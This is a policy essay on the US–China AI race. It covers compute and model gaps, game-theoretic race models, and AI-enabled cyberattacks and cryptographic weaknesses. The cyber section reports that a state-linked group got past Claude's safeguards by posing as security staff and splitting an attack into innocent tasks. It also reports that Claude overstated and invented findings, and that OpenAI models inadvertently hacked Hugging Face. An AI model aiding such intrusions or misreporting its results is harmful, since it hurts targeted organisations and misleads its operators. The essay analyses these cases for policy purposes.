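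US export controls restrict which chips companies may ship to China, although Washington has loosened them repeatedly. They put far fewer limits on chips that Chinese companies rent. Epoch AI notes that the controls generally let Chinese customers use cloud computing outside China, subject to sanctions screening and some limits on use. According to *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, there is no cap on how much a customer may rent, even of Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips, and no provider is known to tell the public or the US government how much Chinese customers rent. This unreported use could be the largest gap in any estimate of Chinese compute.

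Smuggling is another, better-studied gap. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, cites trade data suggesting that $3 billion of chips reached China illegally through Malaysia.

Washington could also change the size of the lead by changing its export rules. The Council on Foreign Relations calculated that exporting three million of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in 2026 would give China more AI computing power than it could produce at home until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. An H200 has more memory than an H100 but the same peak speed, so three million of them would equal about 37 Horingers. The compute gap depends on export rules as well as on Chinese industry. An assessment of the gap should state which rules it assumes, because it will be wrong as soon as they change.

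### Comparing the models

The best Chinese models are some months behind the best public American ones. Press reports usually give the gap as a percentage. Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6 percent in June 2026, down from 9 percent in May and an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous year, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). The gap narrowed partly because Zhipu released GLM-5.2, which topped a ranking for coding by AI agents. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at around 3 percent. China Daily is a state newspaper, but its figure continues the earlier trend.

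The percentage gap between American and Chinese models' test scores can shrink even if the Chinese models remain just as many months behind. Suppose the best American model scores 90 on a test and the best Chinese model scores 81, which is 10 percent lower. Some months later the scores are 98 and 95, a gap of 3 percent. The Chinese model may still only match what the best American model scored five months earlier. The gap can narrow anyway because a maximum score of 100 leaves the leader little room to pull away.

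It is more useful to measure how many months ago an American model first reached the best Chinese model's current score. This lag is best measured on a scale without a low ceiling, such as Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines many benchmarks. If the follower keeps its pace, the lag is roughly how long the leader could stop for safety work before losing first place. In one recent case, DeepSeek took only four months to match OpenAI's first reasoning model. All these comparisons leave out unreleased models, so they may understate or overstate the real lag.

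*Distillation* makes the lead harder to measure. A developer sends a stronger model many questions, collects the answers and trains its own model to give similar ones. This requires no stolen code and much less compute than developing the same behaviour from scratch. OpenAI told the Financial Times in January 2025 that it had evidence of DeepSeek distilling its models. Export controls on chips don't prevent distillation. It helps explain how a country with far less compute can stay only a few months behind, but a follower that relies on it has less to copy as it catches up. A small gap achieved by copying is therefore weak evidence that the follower could take the lead. A gap that widens on new kinds of task, or after the leader stops releasing its best models, would be a sign of copying.

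### Why knowing the score can make things worse

The theory of how a lead affects caution goes back to *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016). In its model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and each team picks a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 minus its "enmity" e, so at an enmity of 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

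If everyone can see everyone's capability, the leader chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by its enmity, up to a maximum of 1. A lead of 0.3 with full enmity gives a safety level of 0.3 and a 70 percent chance of disaster. With half the enmity, the same lead gives a safety level of 0.6. The leader is therefore more cautious when its lead is larger or its enmity is lower.

Armstrong and colleagues also found that more information can raise the risk of disaster. With two teams, full enmity and a µ of 2, both teams choose complete safety if neither knows any capability, even its own, and the risk is zero. The risk is 33 percent if each team knows only its own capability, and 42 percent if both know both capabilities. A team has a reason to gamble once it learns that it is weak, and a reason to hurry once it sees a rival close behind.

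This ranking doesn't always hold. With half the enmity and a µ of 1, which makes skill matter less, the risk is 56 percent when each team knows only its own capability and 42 percent when everything is public. But complete ignorance is never worse than the alternatives in this model.

Measuring the lead is therefore slightly awkward, because a headline that China is 3 percent behind could itself put pressure on American companies to skip a test. The two governments may still have reason to share some information. The model concerns knowledge of capability, whereas Sheehan's argument for openness concerns knowledge of the other side's precautions, which could well calm a race. Armstrong and colleagues themselves note that secrecy makes it harder to build trust. Exchanging safety methods without revealing how strong each side's best AI model is would seem to get most of the benefit.

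### When two countries both accelerate

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND study by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), models the race as a game between two identical countries that each make one choice. A country can develop AGI at a baseline pace, or accelerate by moving resources away from reducing risk. One country is certain to get there first and receives a payoff of A, while the other receives B. The first-mover advantage, A − B, is what a state gains by reaching a capability before its rival. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the other's chance falls to x, which is less than half. Acceleration by either country lowers both countries' payoffs by c, which covers misuse, war between great powers and loss of control.

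Suppose the rival is careful. Being careful as well is worth 0.5A + 0.5B, and accelerating is worth (1 − x)A + xB − c. So accelerating pays when

*(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c*

If one country accelerates, both incur c whatever the other does. Accelerating too then improves the other country's odds without adding to c, so it is always the better response. When the inequality holds, the countries are in a *prisoner's dilemma*, in which both accelerate whatever they expect of each other, although both would prefer mutual caution. When the inequality does not hold, mutual caution and mutual acceleration are both stable, and each country does what it expects the other to do.

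With A = 10, B = 4 and x = 0.3, a country that accelerates alone gains 0.2 × 6 = 1.2 before subtracting the cost c. If c is 1, both countries accelerate and end up with 6 each, instead of the 7 each would get if both were cautious. If c is 2, neither has a reason to accelerate first. An agreement could therefore work by convincing both governments that c is higher, by sharing the benefits so that B is closer to A, or by making acceleration less effective so that x rises towards 0.5.

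The oddest part of the model is that both countries bear c in full even if the careful one wins, and a second accelerating country adds nothing to it. Two accelerating programmes are presumably more dangerous than one. If the second added more than 1.2 to c in this example, a country would stay careful even against an accelerating rival, which the RAND game rules out. Abraham and colleagues list this assumption among those that future work could change.

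They also let the game run over many rounds, with AGI failing to arrive in any given round with probability p. If countries fix their pace at the start, caution is stable when

*((1 − p) ÷ p) × [(0.5 − x)(A − B) − c] < interim return from caution − interim return from accelerating alone*

In the example with a cost of 1, the bracket is 0.2. If there is a 90 percent chance that AGI doesn't arrive in a round, the payoff from caution has to be only 0.02 higher per round than the payoff from accelerating. If the chance is 50 percent, it has to be 0.2 higher. So restraint gets harder as AGI seems to get closer. But accelerating may well have the higher payoff before AGI arrives, since it usually brings products to market sooner.

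Countries that can respond to each other do better, because each can threaten to accelerate permanently if the other accelerates even once. This threat sustains caution if AGI is far enough off and both countries gain more in the meantime from being careful together than from racing together. It only works if each can tell when the other has accelerated, which depends on verification.

### A model with a leader and a follower

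The RAND countries are identical, so the game can't show what a lead does. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model two unequal states that each choose to race towards superintelligence or to pause for maximum safety. Five quantities decide the result:

- Δ is the leader's advantage in capability.
- W is the winner's advantage. A state gets 1 if it wins safely and 1 − W if its rival does. At W = 1 the winner takes everything.
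- C is the cost of uncontrolled superintelligence, on the same scale. At C = 2, catastrophe is as far below zero as two safe victories are above it.
- σ is uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence, and whether anyone can.
- s is the safety level. A pausing state has s = 1. A racing state has s = 0.85, which means a 15 percent chance of catastrophe if it wins.

When both states do the same thing, the leader's chance of winning is

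*P = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−Δ/σ))*

Only the ratio of Δ to σ matters here. At parity, P is 50 percent. When Δ equals σ it is 73 percent, and when Δ is twice σ it is 88 percent. Racing against a pausing rival gives a boost b = (1 − s)/σ, which is 1.5 if σ is 0.1. For either state, if P is its own chance when both do the same, its chance becomes P⁺ when it races alone and P⁻ when it pauses alone:

*P⁺ = P ÷ (P + (1 − P)e^(−b))*

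*P⁻ = P ÷ (P + (1 − P)e^b)*

At parity these come to 82 and 18 percent. Writing s₁ for the state's own safety level and s₂ for its rival's, its expected payoff is

*chance of winning × [s₁ − (1 − s₁)C] + chance of losing × [s₂(1 − W) − (1 − s₂)C]*

The last term makes this race different from an ordinary contest, because a state that loses to a reckless rival still suffers the catastrophe if the rival's system escapes control. The table gives one state's payoffs at parity, with W = 1 and σ = 0.1, for three values of C.

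| What happens | C = 1 | C = 4 | C = 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both pause | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| It races and its rival pauses | 0.57 | 0.20 | −0.53 |
| It pauses and its rival races | 0.06 | −0.31 | −1.04 |
| Both race | 0.28 | −0.18 | −1.08 |

At C = 1, each state does better by racing whether its rival races or pauses, so they end up in a prisoner's dilemma where both get 0.28 instead of the 0.50 they would get if both paused. At C = 4, each does best by copying its rival. At C = 10, each does better by pausing even if its rival races, because winning such a race is so dangerous.

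#### The four thresholds

Setting the payoff from pausing equal to the payoff from racing gives the value of C at which a state changes its mind. Let L be the state's own chance of losing when both do the same thing. It pauses beside a pausing rival if

*C ≥ (W ÷ (1 − s)) × (1 − e^(−b)) × L − 1*

and beside a racing rival if

*C ≥ (sW ÷ (1 − s)) × (e^b − 1) × L − 1*

L is a state's chance of losing the race. If P is the leader's chance of winning, L is 1 − P for the leader and P for the follower. Applying the two formulas to each state gives four thresholds. All rows below use s = 0.85.

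| Setting | Pauses beside a pausing rival if C exceeds | Pauses beside a racing rival if C exceeds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Parity, W = 1, σ = 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| The same with Δ = 0.1, leader | 0.39 | 4.3 |
| The same with Δ = 0.1, follower | 2.8 | 13.4 |
| Parity with W = 0.7 | 0.81 | 5.9 |
| Parity with σ = 0.2 | 0.76 | 2.2 |

A lead of 0.1 makes the leader more cautious because it will probably win anyway and has less to gain from extra speed. The follower becomes less cautious because playing safe leaves it with a 27 percent chance of winning. The effect on an agreement is mixed. A mutual pause needs both states to be willing, so the lead raises the minimum C from 1.6 to the follower's threshold of 2.8. But when C is above 4.3, the leader pauses whatever the follower does, and the follower then does best by pausing too. At parity, this happens only when C is above 8.9.

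If W drops to 0.7, the loser still gets 0.3, perhaps because the winner shares the benefits or can't quickly turn its system into military power. Losing is then less bad, so both thresholds fall. Greater uncertainty also lowers them, because cutting safety gives less of an advantage when nobody knows what it takes to succeed.

#### The four situations

Roussel and colleagues sort the possible outcomes into four situations. In *Safe Harmony*, both states pause. In *Preemption*, both race, and no other outcome is stable. In *Trust*, each state pauses if it expects the other to pause, and races otherwise. In *Subversion*, the leader pauses and the follower races, hoping to overtake it.

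A change in the size of the lead can move two states from one situation to another even if the stakes stay the same. For example, when C = 2, W = 1 and σ = 0.1, states at parity are in Trust, since C lies between 1.6 and 8.9. With a lead of 0.1 they are in Preemption. The follower races whatever the leader does, and the leader would rather race too than pause while the follower races. With a lead of 0.2, the leader's threshold if its rival races drops to 1.4, while the follower's threshold if its rival pauses rises to 3.6. This puts them in Subversion, where the follower races and the leader still pauses because it has a 62 percent chance of winning anyway.

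Roussel and colleagues say that the incentive to race is strongest near parity, but in their formulas it peaks at a slightly larger lead, where the leader would have about a 79 percent chance of winning. At that point the follower is too likely to lose a careful contest, and the leader isn't yet secure enough to ignore the follower.

The model requires a probability of winning, which neither H100-equivalents nor benchmark scores provide. Someone using benchmark scores might put the United States' chance close to 50 percent, while someone using compute might put it at 88 percent. At C = 2, the first person would recommend building trust, and the second would predict that the United States can safely pause but China won't. Anyone applying the model should state the probability they assume and try several values. If the advice changes between 50 and 88 percent, it depends more on how the lead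 is measured than on the theory.

The models also predict that a state with a comfortable lead should be willing to give up part of it for safety. Trump's reluctance to add guardrails is closer to what they predict for a state that believes it is barely ahead, or one that assigns C a very low value.

### Trust dilemma or prisoner's dilemma?

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that anyone who accepts the premises behind a US race to superintelligence should also expect racing to be ruinous. For the sake of argument, it accepts two of those premises itself, that superintelligence gives its first owner a decisive military advantage and that states understand this and act rationally to survive.

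The first danger is war. A superintelligence that gives a decisive advantage must be able to defeat a nuclear deterrent, so China would have good reason to attack an American project before it was finished. Katzke and Futerman consider three reasons China might not attack, and reject each of them. China might not understand what was at stake, but then it wouldn't be racing and the United States would have no need to. The project might stay secret, but that is unlikely when it needs enormous data centres. Or China might hold back because it expected to win, but then the race would be so close that the United States would have no time for safety. Espionage creates a similar problem. If China can steal the research, the American lead is worth little, and if it can't, it has more reason to attack.

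The next danger is loss of control. A decisive advantage requires a very fast jump in AI's ability, because gradual improvement would give other states time to keep up, and methods of control are most likely to fail during such a jump. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely this is. The last danger is domestic, since whoever controlled such a system would have the same decisive advantage over the rest of the United States. Winning the race might therefore end the democracy it was supposed to protect.

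From this they conclude that the race is a *trust dilemma*, in which each side prefers restraint if it expects the same from the other. In their illustration, mutual restraint gives each state a payoff of 10, and mutual racing gives each 1. A state that races alone gets 2 and leaves its rival with 0. (The printed table matches the text only if the column player's payoff is listed first.) With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it sees at least an 11 percent chance that its rival will, so an agreement could work even if checks on compliance were far from perfect.

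That figure comes entirely from the illustration. At parity, Roussel and colleagues' payoffs require 31 percent confidence when C = 4 and 79 percent when C = 2. Both cases count as trust dilemmas, but Washington and Beijing rarely have as much confidence in each other as the second requires. If the race is a trust dilemma, an agreement is possible in principle, but the two governments may never be able to trust each other enough.

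*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND paper (Root, 2026), starts from the prisoner's dilemma. It models the United States and China as players that would both grow fastest by cooperating but are drawn into sabotaging each other. Adding "wonder weapons", repeated play and pre-emptive strikes makes matters worse. Conditions for cooperation appear only when Root adds the accumulating risks of misuse, misalignment and proliferation. Abraham and colleagues found that repeated play can help, so its effect evidently depends on what the players can do to each other between rounds.

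The disagreement is smaller than the labels suggest. RAND's inequality and the thresholds of Roussel and colleagues both allow either game, depending on how the harm from a catastrophe compares with the value of the prize. The remaining dispute is over which game applies, and part of it comes from asking the wrong question. The games differ only in what a state would do if it were sure that its rival had stopped. Roussel and colleagues quote the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, warning that a unilateral moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China". This may be true, but it would be true in both games, so it doesn't show which one applies.

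Watching the United States and China race can't show whether they are in a prisoner's dilemma or a trust dilemma, because they would race in a trust dilemma too if neither trusted the other. Better evidence would come from how one government responds when the other gives up some advantage to show restraint, or from a government's private discussions of what it would do with an unchallenged lead.

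The answer also depends on what "restraint" means. For Katzke and Futerman, mutual restraint means that nobody builds superintelligence. A state that cares only about survival is then safe, so even a modest risk of ruin from racing deters it. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, two states that "pause" still compete, and one of them wins safely. If both states consider losing as bad as catastrophe, as Katzke and Futerman assume a security-minded state would, then C is 0 and both race. With the boost from racing held at its usual value, a state at parity would pause only if racing alone carried a 39 percent risk of ruin. Katzke and Futerman therefore make a strong case for an agreement that stops both projects, but a much weaker one for an agreement that only slows them down.

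It also assumes that states want security and little else. If Qi Haotian is right that both governments also hope to change the status quo, an unchallenged lead is tempting even to a state that feels safe, and the prisoner's dilemma becomes a more plausible model of the race.

### Where the models are weakest

Most of these games consist of a single move, but a real government can pause for six months, watch its rival and start again. If it notices quickly that the rival has carried on, it loses months of progress but not the contest, so a trial pause is less dangerous than it appears in the games' payoff tables. Such a pause works better for the leader than for the follower, and better for large training runs than for progress in software, because large runs need buildings that satellites can see.

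The two-player games also treat each country as a single player, which leaves out the rivalry between American companies. Armstrong and colleagues' model allows more players. With full enmity, a µ of 2 and public information, going from two teams to five raises the risk of disaster from 42 to 67 percent. Under the same conditions but with no information, the risk rises from zero to 60 percent. An agreement between Washington and Beijing would leave much of that pressure in place unless each government also restrained its own companies. Roussel and colleagues also mention elections, since a party facing a vote soon may prefer a policy that its country will regret.

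The assumption of shared beliefs may be the most damaging. Abraham and colleagues suppose that both governments agree on the risks, and Roussel and colleagues treat C as one objective number. But if, at parity, the United States acts on a C of 5 and China on a C of 1, both race. China races whatever the United States does. The United States would pause if China did, but its C is below the 8.9 needed for it to pause while China races. One unworried government can therefore make both race. A mistaken belief about the other government can have the same effect. If both act on a C of 4 but each believes the other acts on a C of 1, both race and get −0.18 instead of the 0.50 they could have had. The American belief that Beijing is racing towards superintelligence could be a mistake of this kind, and it would be harmful even if the rest of American policy were sensible.

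Roussel and colleagues think the perceived cost of losing control is rising. They point to an open letter of March 2023 with more than 30,000 signatures, opinion polls, Biden's executive order on AI safety and the international summits that followed. Trump revoked that order in January 2025, and both governments rejected calls for a slowdown in September 2026. This is good evidence that researchers and the public see the cost as rising, but poor evidence that the people who would have to agree to a pause do.

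The 15 percent risk from racing is the least reliable number in the model. It is based on surveys in which 38 to 51 percent of AI researchers saw at least a 10 percent chance of extremely bad outcomes from AI in general. Using it as the extra risk from racing assumes that a careful state runs no risk. If a careful project had a 10 percent chance of catastrophe, racing would add only 5 percentage points.

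If the extra risk is 5 percent and racing gives the same boost as before, a state at parity pauses beside a pausing rival only when C is above 6.8, up from the original 1.6. Beside a racing rival, the threshold rises from 8.9 to 32. But the model as written ties speed to risk, so a state that takes a third of the risk also gets a third of the boost. The thresholds are then 2.9 beside a pausing rival and 5.2 beside a racing one. The result therefore depends on how much speed a country gains by cutting safety, which none of these studies measures.

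## Estimating the danger from cyberattacks

Models of the race have to assume how much harm a new capability will do, but for cyberattacks analysts can study real cases. Hackers have used AI against real targets, and defenders have used it on real software. These cases leave little doubt that the capabilities are arriving quickly. The danger they create between the United States and China depends on how fast defenders can repair flaws and how each government interprets the intrusions it discovers.

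### From a flaw to a patch

Many intrusions begin with a flaw in software, such as a line of code that lets an outsider corrupt a computer's memory. An attacker has to find the flaw and build an *exploit*, a working method of using it. A defender has to find the flaw, write a *patch* that removes it, and install the patch on every machine that runs the software.

AI speeds up most of these steps. It can read a large program in hours, try out exploits until one works, and draft and test a patch. It helps much less with installation, because a hospital still has to check that the patched software works with its scanners, and a water company may have to wait for a planned shutdown.

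The times below are invented but plausible, and all are in days.

| | Without AI | AI, slow installation | AI, fast installation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Find the flaw | 60 | 5 | 5 |
| Build an exploit | 30 | 2 | 2 |
| Write and test a patch | 14 | 4 | 4 |
| Install it everywhere | 45 | 45 | 2 |
| Exposure if both sides start searching on the same day | 29 | 47 | 4 |
| Exposure if attackers learn of the flaw from the patch | 15 | 43 | 0 |

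Without AI, the attacker has an exploit after 90 days and the defender finishes installing the patch after 119, so some machines are exposed for 29 days. AI cuts the attacker's time to 7 days and the defender's to 54. The exposure grows to 47 days because installation still takes as long as it did before.

The last row covers a flaw that the defender finds and patches before any attacker knows of it. Once the defender releases the patch, attackers can compare the old software with the new to see what changed, and then build an exploit for systems that haven't installed the patch. The length of exposure is the installation time minus the exploit time, regardless of how quickly anyone found the flaw.

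Defenders gain if they can install patches about as fast as attackers can build exploits, or if they get the new AI first. With a 47-day head start but slow installation, defenders finish installing the patch on day 54. An attacker who starts searching with AI on day 47 has an exploit ready that same day. But an attacker who studies the patch without AI after its release on day 9 has an exploit by day 39. Defenders are therefore exposed for 15 days, compared with 47 days without the head start, and only faster installation can remove the remaining exposure.

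### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a group using Claude Code, its AI programming tool, to break into organisations. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a handful of confirmed intrusions among roughly 30 targets, which included technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic says the group worked for the Chinese state.

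The operators got past the model's safeguards by posing as employees of security firms and splitting the attack into tasks that each looked innocent. Claude then did an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, from mapping networks to sorting stolen data by intelligence value. People picked the targets and approved the main steps, such as the move from scouting to attack and the choice of data to take. In one sequence, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes.

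Those times suggest that one operator could keep 24 to 30 such attacks going at once. Anthropic's overall estimate that people did 10 to 20 percent of the work implies a much smaller gain, with the same staff able to do five to ten times as much as before. Part of the difference is probably the time operators had to spend checking Claude's results, because it often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by reporting stolen passwords that didn't work.

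The account is good evidence that AI lets a small team attack many organisations at once, mostly with freely available tools. But it is poor evidence of how well such attacks work, because it gives the number of successes only as "a handful" out of 30, and nobody knows how a human team would have done against the same targets. The campaign also doesn't show how much the race adds to the danger, since the two countries spied on each other long before AI and would probably continue under any AI agreement.

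### What was new about Mythos

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at hacking that the company did not release it to the public. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave selected organisations access to the model and up to $100 million in credits so that they could secure their own software. According to *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, the model had found and exploited *zero-days* (flaws unknown to the software's makers) in every major operating system and web browser.

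Sceptics suspected that Mythos' cyber capabilities had been exaggerated. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) examined the public evidence in June and treated finding flaws and exploiting them as separate skills.

Mythos Preview was clearly much better at exploiting flaws. Epoch AI combined about 15 cyber benchmarks, most of which measure exploit-building, into one index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 percent interval of 3 to 13 months, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some people saw no difference between the two models because they relied on results from an early version of Mythos Preview, or on tests where both models scored close to the maximum.

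The evidence on finding flaws is less clear. The number of serious flaws recorded for 21 notable organisations was 142 percent above its 2025 level in April and 262 percent above it in May. A better model or a sudden rise in spending on the search could explain the increase. The startup AISLE claims that some small, freely available models can recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic had showcased, though recognising a known flaw is easier than finding an unknown one. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, a heavily audited code library that several AI scanners had reportedly already checked.

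Epoch AI concludes that the model's advantage in finding flaws comes mostly from raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws matter. That still helps a lot, because people have to check every report. The leap in exploits is more worrying, because when attackers can turn a published patch into an exploit faster, everyone else has less time to install the patch (last row of the table).

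They also have more patches to install. A company that runs only software from those 21 organisations and used to install 100 serious patches a month would face 362 a month at the May level. If its staff can install 150, the backlog would grow by 212 every month.

On the earlier trend, the best models would have reached this level anyway about seven months later, around November 2026, so Glasswing gave its members a head start of only months. The best Chinese models, many of which anyone can download, are some months further behind. That lag gives defenders more time to prepare, and a race that shortens it leaves them less. This is probably the clearest way the race itself makes cyberattacks more dangerous.

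### Weaknesses in encryption

Encryption relies on mathematical problems that are easy to set and extremely hard to solve. If one of them turns out to be easier than expected, no patch can make it hard again, so users have to replace the encryption method.

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) gave an early sign of this danger, reporting that researchers using Mythos Preview had significantly weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers, and found a new attack on a reduced version of AES, a very widely used cipher. Neither result affected working systems.

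The next discoveries did concern systems in use. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They didn't name the algorithms and are withholding their methods. The weaknesses don't affect the new American standards for *post-quantum* cryptography, which use different mathematics. Both companies now plan to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by mid-2027, a step that had been several years off.

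They had told the US government first. On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA, 2026) told operators of the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" the same move, and called the discoveries and quantum computing together a "significant threat". The same day, the White House cyber office (ONCD), the NSA, and CISA, the other main security agency, said that recent advances in "SI" (their term for AI) did not present "an immediate and widespread threat" to the cryptography in question.

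Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had learned of the discovery from the Americans through classified channels. Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, called the discovery new and valid, according to *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026). Whitehouse saw no immediate threat and didn't expect criminals to be able to use it. The centre kept its end-of-2030 deadline for the highest-priority systems, but Whitehouse stressed that the deadline wasn't optional.

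These statements may be consistent, though they sound contradictory. A weakness that only a few governments could exploit, at great cost and against chosen targets, would be a serious threat to classified networks but a remote one to everyone else. The American wording allows for a threat that is immediate but not widespread. In *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026), experts say there is no evidence that AI has cracked modern encryption. They said this about a day after the first warnings, and an encryption method can be weaker than people believed without being broken.

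Even a slow attack on encryption can do damage because, as the NSA notes, adversaries already store encrypted data in the hope of reading it later. If a foreign ministry needs its messages to stay secret for 20 years and will take four years to replace its encryption, the last messages it sends under the old method are safe only if nobody can break that method for the next 24 years. Unlike a software patch, which protects a machine from the day it is installed, new encryption can't protect messages that a rival has already copied.

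The secrecy gives Chinese officials good reason to worry about what the NSA will do with these discoveries. The NSA spies on foreign communications as well as protecting American ones, so it could gain from a weakness for as long as its targets keep using the old method. Soghoian (2026) argues in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that the official American process for weighing secrecy against safety is biased. However, the public advice to replace old encryption helps China too.

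*NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, a Reuters story in the Jerusalem Post, cites two anonymous sources who say that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic paused AI research on cryptography at the NSA's request. The agency was also considering rules that would require security clearances for sensitive work and let it see important findings first. On 8 December the NSA disputed reports that it had asked for a pause (Barrett 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). The denial is hard to reconcile with the reports, but Sam Altman of OpenAI had said two days earlier that the government was right to make the decisions about such research.

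If there was a pause, it was a narrow exception to Washington's refusal to slow AI down. The government would have held back one capability for its own safety, without waiting for China to do the same. Soghoian thinks that telling the laboratories to stop is unwise and won't work. Anthropic and OpenAI point out that "American labs are not the only research labs". People use that argument to justify almost any kind of racing, but it is stronger than usual here, because finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to replace what is vulnerable.

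### Why both capitals worry

Spying and sabotage require much the same access to a network. In one of the 2025 intrusions, Claude created a hidden account that let the attackers return, and the group apparently passed its access on to other teams. Attackers could use such an account to copy files for years, shut down a power station or damage a rival's AI project. In February 2024, American agencies said that a Chinese group called Volt Typhoon had entered the networks of energy, water and transport operators so that it could disrupt them in a crisis.

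An intruder in a water plant's control systems is more likely to be preparing sabotage than one in a ministry's email, because the control systems hold few secrets worth stealing. But a spy may also want to understand a rival's infrastructure, and a government that finds intruders in its nuclear command systems may act before it learns whether they are spies or saboteurs.

Identifying who is responsible for a cyberattack takes longer than the attack itself. Anthropic spent ten days mapping the campaign, even though the attackers were using its own product. It did not explain in its account how it identified their sponsor. MITRE, an American non-profit that catalogues hackers' methods, says only that the group had a "likely China nexus". Anthropic also campaigns for tighter chip controls against China. It may well be right about the sponsor, but a government deciding whether to retaliate would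 want more evidence. Future attackers could run a downloaded model on their own machines, where no company would see their requests.

Anthropic expects less experienced groups to become capable of large cyberattacks. If one of them hit a power grid in the United States or China during a crisis over Taiwan, the government of the country attacked would suspect the other. Some intrusions are also unintended. In July 2026, OpenAI models inadvertently hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

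An invented calculation shows how automation could raise the risk of war even if no single attack became more harmful. Suppose one country discovers 20 intrusions a year in its vital services, and 1 in 20 of them comes to light during a crisis. The government mistakes 1 in 10 of those for the start of an attack, and 1 in 20 of these mistakes leads to fighting:

*20 × 0.05 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005 a year*

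That is one war in 200 years. If AI makes intrusions five times as common, the rate rises to one in 40 years. A reliable way for the two governments to warn and question each other might halve the number of mistakes, lowering the rate to one in 80 years. Only the difference between these last two rates is due to the race being unmanaged. The rest of the increase comes from the technology.

Defensive measures can also cause accidents. An organisation that skips its usual tests to fix a flaw in two days may crash its own systems. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled millions of Windows computers and disrupted airlines and hospitals, with no attacker involved. During a crisis, officials could easily mistake such an outage for the rival's first attack.

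Alibaba's ban on using Claude internally showed that China fears American models as well as American hackers. Chinese users have reason to be cautious even if the reported "backdoor" doesn't exist. Anthropic could reconstruct the 2025 campaign because the attackers' requests passed through its systems, and an honest Chinese company's requests would pass through them too.

Project Glasswing is also less reassuring to the Chinese government. The partners that Epoch AI names, such as Mozilla, Cloudflare and Amazon's AWS, are American. When Mozilla fixes a flaw in its browser, users in China get the fix too, so the programme makes them safer. But Chinese officials can't check whether Americans report every flaw they find or keep some to use in attacks.

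### Does AI favour defence?

There is a good case that AI will favor defenders in the long run. A program contains a limited number of serious flaws, and a properly fixed flaw stays fixed. Developers can search their own code before they release it, and many defenders can search at the same time. Mythos Preview, a very strong model, found almost nothing in curl, which others had already searched thoroughly. Epoch AI uses this result to question how new the model's abilities were, but it is also encouraging for defenders.

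The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), makes a similar argument about encryption. Engineers are already replacing the old methods, so AI that can find weaknesses has arrived in time to test the new ones. Green allows that AI could instead undermine all the hard mathematical problems that encryption could use.

The transition could be dangerous because the machines already in use will take time to protect. NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn* reports that in June intelligence agencies of the English-speaking allies said of AI-powered attacks: "The timeline is not years, it is months". In August more than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, warned that hospitals, water plants and other organisations had only months to prepare, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning*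 (2026). Some of these companies sell the defences they recommend, but their warning is consistent with how long defences take to install. The NSA notes that cryptographic checks built into hardware may be impossible to update, in which case owners would have to replace the device.

Both cases can be right, because they concern different periods and different machines. Whitehouse says post-quantum encryption already protects about 70 percent of British internet traffic, and that people whose devices update automatically will get it without doing anything. A small water company with 20-year-old controllers won't get automatic updates, and sabotage there could do far more harm than a stolen browser password. So the long-run case is a poor guide to how the targets that matter most in a conflict will fare over the next few years. Delaying the spread of hacking tools would help those targets only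 if their owners used the time to secure them.

### Test scores and quiet months

A benchmark score doesn't directly measure harm, though assessors often treat it as if it does. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, found the model more capable than earlier ones, especially in simulated attacks with many stages. It completed one simulated attack from start to finish in 3 of 10 attempts, and no other model had ever completed it. But Quinn reports that the institute couldn't determine whether the model could attack well-defended systems.

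Tests are often easier than real attacks. ExploitGym, one of the benchmarks in Epoch AI's index, gives the model a description of each flaw and switches off the standard protections. OpenAI counts a simulated network as solved if the model succeeds in at least 1 of 16 attempts. A model with a 10 percent chance of success per attempt would solve 81 percent of networks by this measure. Against a real company, the first few failures might set off an alarm.

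To turn a model's score into an estimate of harm, an assessor has to know who can use the model and what they want, how well the likely targets defend themselves, and how fast the victims could recover. An estimate that rises with every new score while these factors stay the same is measuring the model's skill rather than the harm it could cause.

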